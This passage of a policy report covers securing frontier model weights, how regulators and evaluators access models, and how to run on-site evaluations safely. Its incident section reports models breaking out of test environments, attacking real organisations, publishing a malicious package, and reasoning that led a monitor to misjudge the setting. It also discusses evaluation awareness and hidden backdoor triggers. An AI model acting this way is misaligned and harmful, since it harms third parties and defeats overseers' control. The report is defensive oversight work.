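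In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to protect its riskiest models against hacking and exfiltration, but for the highest risk category only as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under that wording, Meta could limit the security of its most dangerous models because of cost. Meta declined to sign the EU Code of Practice and xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act still applies to both companies' qualifying models in the EU.

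These documents state what the companies intend or claim, so they are only as strong as policies and self-reports as evidence. Anthropic looks worse than some of the others partly because it publishes more about its weaknesses. If a regulator penalised a company for disclosing weaknesses without pressing the others for the same details, it would encourage all of them to publish less.

### Questions for an assessor

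An assessor with little time should start with the exported access list and the report of the latest attack exercise. A developer that has been testing its defences can produce both within a day.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| Which attackers do you not expect to stop? | "We protect against all threats", or an exclusion that covers everyone who works near the weights |
| How many people and AI agents could read the weights today? | A figure from a policy, or one that leaves out administrators and suppliers' staff |
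| Where is every copy? | A list of the servers that customers use, with no snapshots or research copies |
| How long would it take to steal the smallest useful copy? | A calculation for the full file, or for only one of several networks |
| Who last tried to steal a test file, where did they start, and how much got out? | "Nobody got in", with no written report |
| What could the outside reviewers see, and who decided? | Only documents that the company selected |
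| Which serious failures did you find this year, and how? | None, or only those that outsiders reported |
| Who outside the company has read the parts you redacted? | Nobody |
| What happens if a new model is ready before its protection is? | The launch date stays the same, or nobody has the authority to delay training |

A developer may have good reasons not to put some of these answers in writing, but it can still show the assessor the records on its own premises.

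## Choosing how a regulator or evaluator gets access

Records and interviews can show how a developer protects its weights, but a regulator or evaluator has to test the model to find out what it can do. They first have to decide how much of the model the tests must reveal and where the weights will be while the tests run. These decisions are separate because almost any test, including one that studies the model's internals, can run on a copy that stays on the developer's machines. An evaluator can therefore usually get the depth of access it needs without creating another copy that could be stolen.

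### What each kind of test needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave each token, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and change what happens inside the model as it runs.

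| Question | What the test requires | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards stop dangerous requests? | Prompts sent to the normal product | Black-box |
| What could the model do without safeguards? | A "helpful-only" version, which never learned to refuse, with the classifiers off | Black-box |
| How likely is a rare harmful answer? | The probability of each token | Grey-box |
| Could further training bring out a hidden ability? | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Grey-box |
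| Does a secret trigger change the model's behaviour? | Gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output | White-box |
| Do the model's internals contradict its answer? | Activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a prompt | Grey-box to read some, white-box to change them |

These boundaries aren't settled. For example, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) classes some gradient tests as grey-box. The two sides may mean different things by "grey-box", so an access agreement should list the exact signals and permissions. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights.

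Testing a model only through its outputs can miss rare behaviour. Suppose Larkmoor's model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but customers may ask millions of times. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can calculate how often the model would write a given dangerous answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The result covers only that exact wording, so the evaluator has to repeat the calculation for other harmful versions.

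Hidden triggers are even harder to find from outside. If someone has tampered with a model so that it misbehaves after a particular three-word phrase, an evaluator with 50,000 possible words to choose from would have to try up to 125 trillion phrases. Gradients narrow the search by showing which changes to the input push the model towards the bad behaviour. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have been unreliable for detecting both such backdoors and jailbreaks.

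A poor result can also mislead. A model that fails a test on making a weapon may lack the knowledge, may be refusing, or may have received a badly written prompt. It may also have recognised that it was being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaved differently. Participants at a May event held by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, thought investigating this might require access to a model's raw reasoning and internal representations, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*. They also thought API access was no longer sufficient for the most advanced models.

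Deeper access doesn't guarantee an answer, because even developers understand only part of what happens inside their models. Evaluators also need time and background information. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run its existing tests but can hardly design new ones or repeat those that failed. Background information can be as brief as a yes or no. For instance, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict its own results, which helped METR interpret those findings without seeing OpenAI's internal reports.

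### Six routes to the model

| Route | What the evaluator can test | Who holds the weights | What the developer can revoke | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | The released product with its safeguards | Developer | The account | Safeguards hide the model's full abilities; testing starts only after release |
| API with safeguards removed | Dangerous abilities and, with extra functions, some internals | Developer | The account | Whoever steals the login gets an unguarded model |
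| Remote session on the developer's machines | Potentially everything | Developer | The session and account | An attacker takes over the evaluator's laptop |
| On-site access | Everything | Developer | Entry passes, accounts and machines | The developer watches or stages the tests; travel uses up time |
| Weights carried to a government secure facility | Everything, given enough computing power | Developer and government | Nothing, unless the government cooperates | An insider steals the copy, or the government keeps it |
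| Weights sent over the internet | Everything, on the evaluator's own computers | Developer and every recipient | Nothing reliable | A thief robs the weakest recipient, or a recipient makes more copies |

The public API gives evaluators the shallowest access, but it is the only route where they can open an ordinary account under another name, so the developer can't prepare for the test. This makes it a good way to check whether the model customers use behaves like the one the developer showed to evaluators.

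Removing the safeguards lets an evaluator measure what the model can really do, but also makes the account more valuable. Charnock and colleagues point out that a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack. Token probabilities are also sensitive, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Larkmoor therefore gives each evaluator only the functions their tests require, and the account expires automatically on the last day.

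A remote session gives the evaluator a screen and keyboard for a machine in Larkmoor's data centre. The weights stay there, but the evaluator's laptop is outside Larkmoor's control, and anyone who hacks it gets the evaluator's access. The egress limit is then the main protection. At Larkmoor's limit of one gigabyte a day, an attacker who controlled the session for all 20 days could take 20 gigabytes, or 4% of a 500-gigabyte compressed copy of the weights. The attacker could also see the tests and their results, which may be useful even without the weights. Protected hardware can make remote sessions safer, but it also has limits.

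On-site access removes the laptop and the outside connection. The evaluators work in a room Larkmoor controls, on machines it supplies or has checked, and leave with their findings. Evaluators who visit several developers may still carry ideas from one to another.

If Larkmoor sends the weights over the internet, encryption can protect them on the way, but the recipient has to decrypt them to run the model, so the danger is mostly at the destination. The recipient also needs about 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run Larkmoor's model. Fully fine-tuning it by a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes in total, which would fill 200 such GPUs. Few evaluators own that many, so most would put the weights on a rented cloud service, which would give thieves another company to attack.

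### How extra copies multiply the risk

Every copy of the weights outside the developer adds a site to defend, and a thief can choose the easiest one to break into. Evaluators are usually much smaller than developers. At SL4, RAND expects a security team of about 100 people, which is probably more than many evaluators employ in total. An evaluator that holds models from several developers is also a better target than any one of those developers, because a single break-in would yield every model it holds.

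Each evaluator that holds a copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft. Suppose Larkmoor has a 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and five evaluators that each hold a copy for the whole year have a 5% chance each. If these chances are independent, the probability that none of the six has the weights stolen is 0.98 × 0.95⁵, or about 76%. The chance of at least one theft is therefore about 24%.

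If the same five evaluators visit Larkmoor instead, and each visit adds a 0.2% chance of theft, the total chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.998⁵, or about 3%.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Larkmoor alone | 2% |
| Five evaluators hold copies, 5% each | 24% |
| The same, but Larkmoor halves its own risk to 1% | 23% |
| Five evaluators hold copies and are as secure as Larkmoor, 2% each | 11% |
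| Five evaluators hold copies for one month, at a yearly rate of 5% | 4% |
| Five on-site visits, 1% each | 7% |
| Five on-site visits, 0.2% each | 3% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them with real ones, but some of the comparisons hold for a wide range of figures. Once weaker organisations have copies, Larkmoor gains almost nothing by improving its own security. Even if the evaluators are as secure as Larkmoor, giving them copies raises the risk more than fivefold. On-site access is safer whenever a visit adds less risk than holding a copy. This is likely, because visitors stay for only a few weeks and Larkmoor's own controls still apply.

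The assumption of independence makes distribution look worse than it may be. If a thief could break into either all five evaluators or none, because they used the same software with the same flaw, the total would be about 7% instead of 24%. The comparison also depends on how long the evaluators keep the weights. If they keep copies for a month, the total comes close to the on-site figure, but only if every evaluator then deletes the file, including backups and fine-tuned versions. Larkmoor can ask for a signed statement that they have done so, but it can't check. If a recipient leaks the file, as seems to have happened with LLaMA, Larkmoor can't recall it.

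### RUSI's study of access and risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, RUSI, May 2026) is the most detailed public study of these risks. It draws on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers, who took part in three online workshops between October and December 2025 or gave individual advice. Some also reviewed drafts in early 2026.

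Hurel and colleagues name seven categories of risk: theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, tampering with the model, jailbreaks, access that continues after an evaluation has ended, and capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how a developer trained a model to build a similar one. They treat weaponisation, meaning the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

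They then match these risks with types of access. The summary of the study counts six types and the main text seven, while the matrix itself has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. These are some of its ratings:

| Type of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
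| Reading the model's internals | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack is likely. Across all the risks, Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. They found that every type carries some risk, since even someone who sees only outputs can distil the model.

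The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some are debatable. For example, an evaluator who could still read the weights months after finishing the work would seem to be a serious risk, but that cell of the matrix is empty. The matrix also sorts access by what the evaluator can see or change, regardless of where the weights are. Reading the internals is rated "high" for theft whether the evaluator sits in a guarded room at the developer's data centre or has the file at home. A developer can use the matrix to decide which permissions need the most protection, but has to compare the access routes separately.

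Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls for these risks. To prevent theft, they recommend environments that data can't leave, session logs, screening of the evaluator's staff, and a contractual duty to destroy data. To prevent access from outlasting the evaluation, they recommend credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for ending the evaluation. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls and share responsibility for most of the others with evaluators. The table of controls has no row for tampering with the model, but some of its other measures, such as fine-tuning in an isolated environment, would help.

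Google supported the study, financially or otherwise, and would have to grant the kind of access it discusses. The study nevertheless shows little sign of exaggerating the dangers of access, since Hurel and colleagues argue that developers' security concerns are holding back useful evaluations and that good controls would allow more of them.

The study also leaves out government regulators and law enforcement. Its list of risks applies to them too, because a thief can steal a civil servant's password as easily as a researcher's. The contractual controls are harder to apply to them, because Larkmoor can require a private evaluator to pass a security assessment before it grants access, but may have no right to refuse a regulator who fails one.

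### "Preferred but currently unfeasible"

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site testing to remote testing because the developer keeps control of the weights and is less likely to lose data, but they called on-site testing "currently unfeasible". They reasoned that AI has no international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that governments may see foreign inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty or suspect them of spying. Tlaie and Farrell recommended voluntary visits and better protection for remote evaluations until governments agree on such a body.

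They describe 12 example threats that show why remote testing needs that protection. They rate each threat by the attacker's resources, using RAND's five categories, and by how much deliberate effort the attack requires. Several begin with something the evaluator does, such as storing a password carelessly, answering a phishing message or sharing a test environment with another project. At the upper end, a state uses a zero-day exploit to break into the evaluator's systems. An API key that someone accidentally posts online scores lowest on both scales, since anybody who finds it can use it.

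Tlaie and Farrell thought the most promising technical remedy was hardware that shields data from the machine's operator, though they didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of weights. They thought computing directly on encrypted weights was far from ready for large language models. They also recommended isolated networks, bandwidth limits, confidentiality training, and contracts with penalties, as long as the contracts don't stop whistleblowers.

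"Unfeasible" is too strong for most on-site testing, because the objection concerns compulsory visits by foreign inspectors. It hardly applies to an evaluator the developer invites, or to a regulator visiting a data centre in its own country. It matters more for the European Union, which may want to inspect models whose developers and data centres are mostly in the United States. An EU team can visit with the developer's consent, but the American government might object to the team examining a model that the government considers important to national security.

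### Objections to on-site testing

Some evaluators distrust on-site access because the developer can watch. If Larkmoor records every prompt, it learns what the regulator is worried about and may train the next model to pass those tests. To protect its weights, Larkmoor needs to know who entered the room, which accounts they used and how many bytes left the machine, but it doesn't need to read the prompts. The regulator can keep the test records and bring its questions on an encrypted drive that never leaves its possession. The regulator could still hide part of the weights in its results, so someone, perhaps a person both sides have chosen, has to review the results before they leave.

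Because the developer controls the machines, it could also show evaluators a safer model than the one it uses. Before release, evaluators can record a hash of the weights they test and later ask for proof that the released model has the same hash. After release, they can send the same prompts to the public service from an ordinary account and compare the results. A mismatch does not necessarily mean the developer deceived them, since developers often keep changing a model until launch. The hash check also depends on the program that calculates it, so evaluators should bring their own software or ask for signed proof from the hardware.

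Developers can also stage a visit in less technical ways, by choosing which staff answer questions or tidying up before the team arrives. A regulator can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by choosing the model version from the developer's inventory on the day and asking to speak to staff it picks itself. A visit provides stronger evidence when both sides want to know what the model can do than when the developer is suspected of lying.

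A more practical objection is the time and money that travel takes. A small country's regulator may have only a few people who can test a frontier model, and sending all of them abroad for a month stops their other work. Money is less of an obstacle. If four testers flew to Larkmoor for $1,500 each and stayed 28 nights at $350 a night, the trip would cost about $45,000. Renting 32 GPUs to run a copy at home for the same period would cost $32,000 to $65,000 at the prices used earlier, and the regulator would also have to pay for guards, secure rooms and security staff.

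A regulator that received a copy of the model would also face the shortage of skilled people, and the shortage could be worse because the regulator would have to run the model without the developer's engineers. Small regulators can share a team and its findings, which also reduces the number of visits. A developer could open a secured room near several regulators and connect it to the data centre. Evaluators would still work remotely, but in a room and on machines the developer had checked, which avoids the weakness of using their own laptops.

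On-site testing also takes up the developer's staff time, because someone has to escort the visitors, fix their accounts and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do for auditors, and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every visit from the beginning.

Larkmoor combines the routes. Evaluators start with an API that has the safeguards removed, which is enough for most questions about dangerous abilities. If the results are worrying or unclear, a smaller team visits to examine the model's internals. After release, the evaluators check the public service from ordinary accounts. Nobody outside Larkmoor receives the weights, and most evaluators never need to travel.

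### When a government facility is better

Some tests use information that evaluators can't legally take to a company's office. For example, to find out whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, evaluators may need to compare its answers with classified facts. Those facts have to stay in a government facility, so the evaluators need either a copy of the model there or a highly restricted connection to it.

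A government facility may also be the safer place. Leading developers seem to be at around SL3, and a facility built for military secrets, with no outside network and vetted staff, could be much stronger. If it has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing its copy and all five evaluators work there instead of visiting Larkmoor, the total risk is about 2.5%, slightly less than with five on-site visits. The 0.5% is as much a guess as the other figures, but if these guesses are right, one well-guarded copy adds much less risk than five ordinary ones.

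A government copy may also be justified when the developer is under investigation. A regulator that suspects the developer has altered a model or its records will want to test a version the developer can't change. It will also want such a version if it has to preserve the model as evidence for a trial.

The disadvantages are serious. The developer can't revoke the copy and has to trust the government to destroy it, though an intelligence agency might want to keep using a model that is good at finding software flaws. Once one government has this arrangement, a second may ask for the same, adding another copy. Many regulators also have no such facility, or have a secure one with far too few GPUs.

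A developer that agrees should insist on a single encrypted copy, which two people carry by hand while the key travels separately. The facility should run it without a network connection, and the developer's staff should be present when the government destroys the disks. If the government won't accept those terms, on-site testing at the developer is usually better for everything except the classified questions.

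### Legal powers to demand access

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands access. A provider that refuses a demand can be fined. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027, a year later than for newer models, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

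The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. The Commission may ask for access through an API, or for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline, and can set minimum speeds so that a provider can't obstruct the tests with a slow connection.

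The regulation doesn't specify whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy or examining them on the provider's machines, so the Commission has to decide each time. A provider that wants an on-site evaluation should therefore propose one during the structured dialogue, before the Commission writes its decision, and offer a room, machines and tools good enough for the tests.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logs that could track or record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. This addresses the concern that the developer will watch the tests, but the same logs might reveal a thief using an evaluator's account. Larkmoor's arrangement, which records people and data volumes but not prompts, would largely meet both needs. The qualifier "to the extent necessary" gives a provider grounds to propose it.

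The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must first assess their security protocols, and it can dismiss experts who fail to protect confidential information. The regulation sets no minimum security level, so the Commission could send weights to an expert whose security is much weaker than the developer's. The Commission must also consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may count against the most experienced evaluators, many of whom work for the developers they test.

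In Britain, testing has depended on developers' cooperation. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, which shows that a government can assess many models without compelling developers to take part. But a body that relies on goodwill has to accept the access and time developers give it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

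The United States has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has tested models before release under voluntary agreements and has focused on national security since 2025. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also says the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before an advanced model is released, would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. If that is right, American testing is already less voluntary than the agreements suggest.

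The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would go furthest towards on-site access. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on November 19, 2026 and asked for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent organisations to check developers instead of having the government test models directly.

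Permanent evaluators would avoid several problems with visits. They could examine a model during training, would lose no time to travel, and would be hard to deceive with a staged demonstration. But they would also be insiders. If five of them joined the 12 people who can request access to Larkmoor's weights, the illustrative chance that at least one person helps a thief in a given year would rise from about 1.2% to 1.7%. Larkmoor would want them to follow the same rules as its own staff, including getting a second person's approval. Evaluators who spend years at one company may also become too friendly with it, so the government would have to move them between developers, and they would take what they had learned to the next one.

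The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Until then, an American regulator who wants to see more than a model's outputs will usually need the developer's agreement. The regulator is more likely to get it by offering to examine the weights where the developer keeps them than by asking for a copy.

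## Running a secure on-site evaluation

An on-site evaluation keeps the weights on the developer's premises, but it also puts outside evaluators in a room with machines that can read the weights. The developer and the evaluators have to agree on most of the protections before the visit, because rules are hard to negotiate after a violation.

Suppose a regulator sends four testers to Larkmoor for 20 working days. They want to know whether an unreleased model has a hidden trigger and how much it could help someone break into computers, so they need white-box access.

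| When | Step | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks before | Agree on scope, legal terms and who settles disputes | Signed agreement |
| Six weeks before | Vet the visitors; tell staff what they may discuss | Dated checks; written rules |
| Two weeks before | Prepare the room and machines, and try to break out of them | Test report |
| First day | Confirm which model is on the machines; load the secret questions | Hash signed by both sides |
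| Every day | Test under named accounts, with two people present and live monitoring | Matching logs |
| Last week | Review the results that will leave | List of approved files |
| Last day | Close accounts, seal the evidence, wipe the machines | Signed list of disks |
| Next 30 days | Settle objections and publish | Final report |

### Agreeing on scope and legal terms

The scope lists the model versions, tests, internal signals, machines and dates. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Larkmoor's scope therefore includes two training snapshots and the version its own staff already use.

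A general promise of access is a poor substitute for such a list. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-level access". In November the company announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of partners but agreed that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. At Larkmoor, "employee-level access" could mean either the permissions of the 12 people who can request the weights or those of a salesperson.

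The pilot is still a useful model for a long visit. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, evaluations and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover scope, the secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Larkmoor uses the same headings for its agreement.

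The legal terms cover what happens if something goes wrong. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, and that the agreement require notice of any security breach. They also suggest banning evaluators from saving outputs to train another model, and protecting good-faith research from legal claims. Larkmoor sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting both dangerous capabilities and breaches. Tlaie and Farrell also recommend listing out-of-scope activities and holding training where evaluators practise responding to a breach. A regulator may have legal duties that no contract can remove, so the agreement gives those duties priority.

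### What staff may tell the evaluators

A tester who gets a strange result will want to ask the people who built the model. Those people need to know in advance what they may tell the tester. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows that their jobs can depend on this.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't explain further.

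The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

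An outsider can't judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. With a written list of what staff could tell METR, OpenAI could have pointed to the rule the researchers broke, or the researchers could have shown that they broke none. As things stand, a cautious employee may decide to tell the next evaluator as little as possible.

METR is investigating incidents involving Claude models. Anthropic says its agreement with METR allows employees to share confidential information with METR and initially runs for eight weeks. OpenAI's November protocols also have a section on discussions with employees.

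Larkmoor gives its staff a one-page list of what they may tell the testers. They may discuss the tested model's behaviour, the company's own test results and any known failures. They have to ask a named coordinator before explaining training methods, and they may not reveal passwords or the layout of the security systems. The coordinator answers within one working day, and the person who settles disputes decides any request still open after that. Staff may talk to the testers without a manager present, and Larkmoor promises not to punish anyone for an answer the list allows. The list includes a reminder that it doesn't limit their legal right to report wrongdoing.

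### People, room and machines

The regulator vets its own testers and confirms the vetting results to Larkmoor. Larkmoor receives the testers' names six weeks in advance and may object to a person for a stated reason, such as recent work for a rival developer. The agreement also requires testers to wait six months before taking a job with Larkmoor or a competitor.

Larkmoor provides a room with a lock, a camera that shows people but not screens, and a cupboard outside for phones. The machines in the room have no wireless hardware, and their spare ports are blocked. One cable connects them to a small group of servers that hold the model and have no other connection.

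Because the testers can't download anything during the visit, they send a list of the software they need, and Larkmoor scans and installs it. They also try out their code beforehand on a freely available model, since each day that four people spend repairing a broken tool takes up 5% of the visit.

Larkmoor then has to check that the machines are isolated. In the summer of 2026, two leading organisations found that their test environments had failed to contain the models they were testing.

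### The evaluation incidents of summer 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins it reported in July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. Each model was trying to find a secret piece of text on a fictional company's computers but attacked a real organisation instead.

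The models used mostly basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was available.

The three cases involved only six runs, so spot checks would probably have missed them. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

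US Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic that the earliest of the first three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. He asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. These questions matter for any host, because an automatic alert for outside connections could have revealed the mistake on the first day.

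The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in its July test. It had deliberately left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it, but nobody had set up monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring eventually flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the models' actions against real targets had begun three days earlier.

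All these incidents involved models acting on the outside world, and none involved stolen weights. Anthropic's test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems. But a connection that lets a model attack a third party can also carry data out, and in a white-box evaluation the test machines hold the weights. AISI responded quickly by ordinary standards, but an hour is long enough to copy Larkmoor's weights twice through a ten-gigabit connection.

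Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If engineers mistakenly leave a connection open in 2% of set-ups, there is a 64% chance of this happening at least once over 50 evaluations. If a separate test before each evaluation catches 95% of those mistakes, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 5%.

The second layer has to work when the first one fails. Anthropic later tested some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, on the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A simple alarm on the network cable wouldn't have been misled this way because it doesn't read the model's reasoning.

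In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. An evaluation host therefore can't rely on a model to notice unintended internet access and avoid using it.

### What Anthropic now requires of partners

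Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with a new set of practices. These practices apply to every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally. The last column shows how Larkmoor adapts them for its visitors.

| Anthropic's practice | Problem it addresses | Larkmoor's version |
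|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, with the set-up checked before every evaluation | Connections left open by mistake | A program tries to reach outside addresses each morning; any reply cancels testing |
| The model first looks for ways out of the test environment, under close supervision | Unknown flaws, such as the one OpenAI's models used to escape | Two days of escape attempts before the visitors arrive |
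| Evaluators confirm that each task has a solution | Models that search elsewhere when their target is offline | A tester checks the intended solution to each task |
| Every prompt sets limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" | Models that take a false statement about the environment as permission | Limits copied from the signed scope |
| A live monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends a run that breaks the limits | Harmful behaviour that continues for hours or days | Two monitors, one run by each side |

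Anthropic allows exceptions to the internet rule if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. AISI now also requires a specific reason for internet access. Larkmoor doesn't allow exceptions on machines connected to weights, so testers bring copies of any public software or websites a test needs.

The rule about instructions can interfere with some tests. A regulator may want to know whether a model respects limits that nobody has mentioned, so the prompt has to leave them out. Larkmoor permits such tests because its network has no route to the internet, regardless of what is in the prompt.

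### Confirming the model and protecting the questions

On the first morning, the testers hash the weights with their own software. If the machines read two gigabytes a second, this takes about 17 minutes. The testers must hash the copy they will run, because a compressed version has a different hash and may give slightly different answers. They repeat the check on the last day and on one day Larkmoor doesn't know in advance.

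A matching hash doesn't show that the settings around the model are the same, so both sides also record the system prompt, the active filters, and the sampling settings.

The testers unlock the encrypted drive that holds their questions only when they need it, and Larkmoor keeps the text of the prompts out of its logs. An administrator with remote access could still copy the questions from the servers' memory, so Larkmoor disables remote administration for the whole visit. If a server needs repair, a tester watches the technician work on it.

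Even so, the regulator assumes that some questions may leak. It uses only 200 of its 400 real questions and mixes them with decoys. When Larkmoor's next model is ready, the regulator tests it on all 400. Suppose the model gets 85% of the questions it used before right, but only 60% of the unused ones. If the regulator split the questions at random, that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Larkmoor may have trained on the used questions, deliberately or by accident.

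### While the tests run

Each tester has an account in their own name that works only during the agreed hours and expires on the last day. A shared account would be easier to set up, but if an intruder used it, Larkmoor couldn't tell which tester the password came from. Even closely held models face this risk. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos in 2026 after a chain of breaches involving third-party tools.

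Nobody is ever alone in the room. During working hours, a Larkmoor escort sits where they can see the equipment but not the screens. At night, both sides put a numbered seal on the door. The seals protect the regulator as well, because a Larkmoor employee could otherwise change the model or copy the questions after the testers leave.

Both sides keep the same log. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry would alter every hash that follows. At the end of each day, the two team leaders compare and sign the latest hash. Because each side holds a signed copy, this gives most of the protection of the blockchain that Tlaie and Farrell suggest for making records tamper-evident, with much less equipment.

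The log includes the prompts and answers, encrypted with a key that only the regulator has. Larkmoor can't read them, and the regulator can't alter them later without Larkmoor noticing. In a dispute, the regulator can give the key to whoever has to resolve it. Casar's exchange with Anthropic shows why outsiders want their own copy. He objected that nobody outside the company could test its claims about the incidents while it withheld the logs.

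Larkmoor and the regulator divide the live monitoring to keep the questions secret from Larkmoor. The regulator's monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions, which requires reading the prompts. Larkmoor's monitor sees only connections, logins and amounts of data. Either monitor can end a run.

They also agree on a stop rule before the visit. A run ends automatically if:

- a machine tries to contact an address that isn't on the approved list
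- more data leaves the servers than the limit allows
- the model takes an action outside the written scope
- someone connects an unknown device

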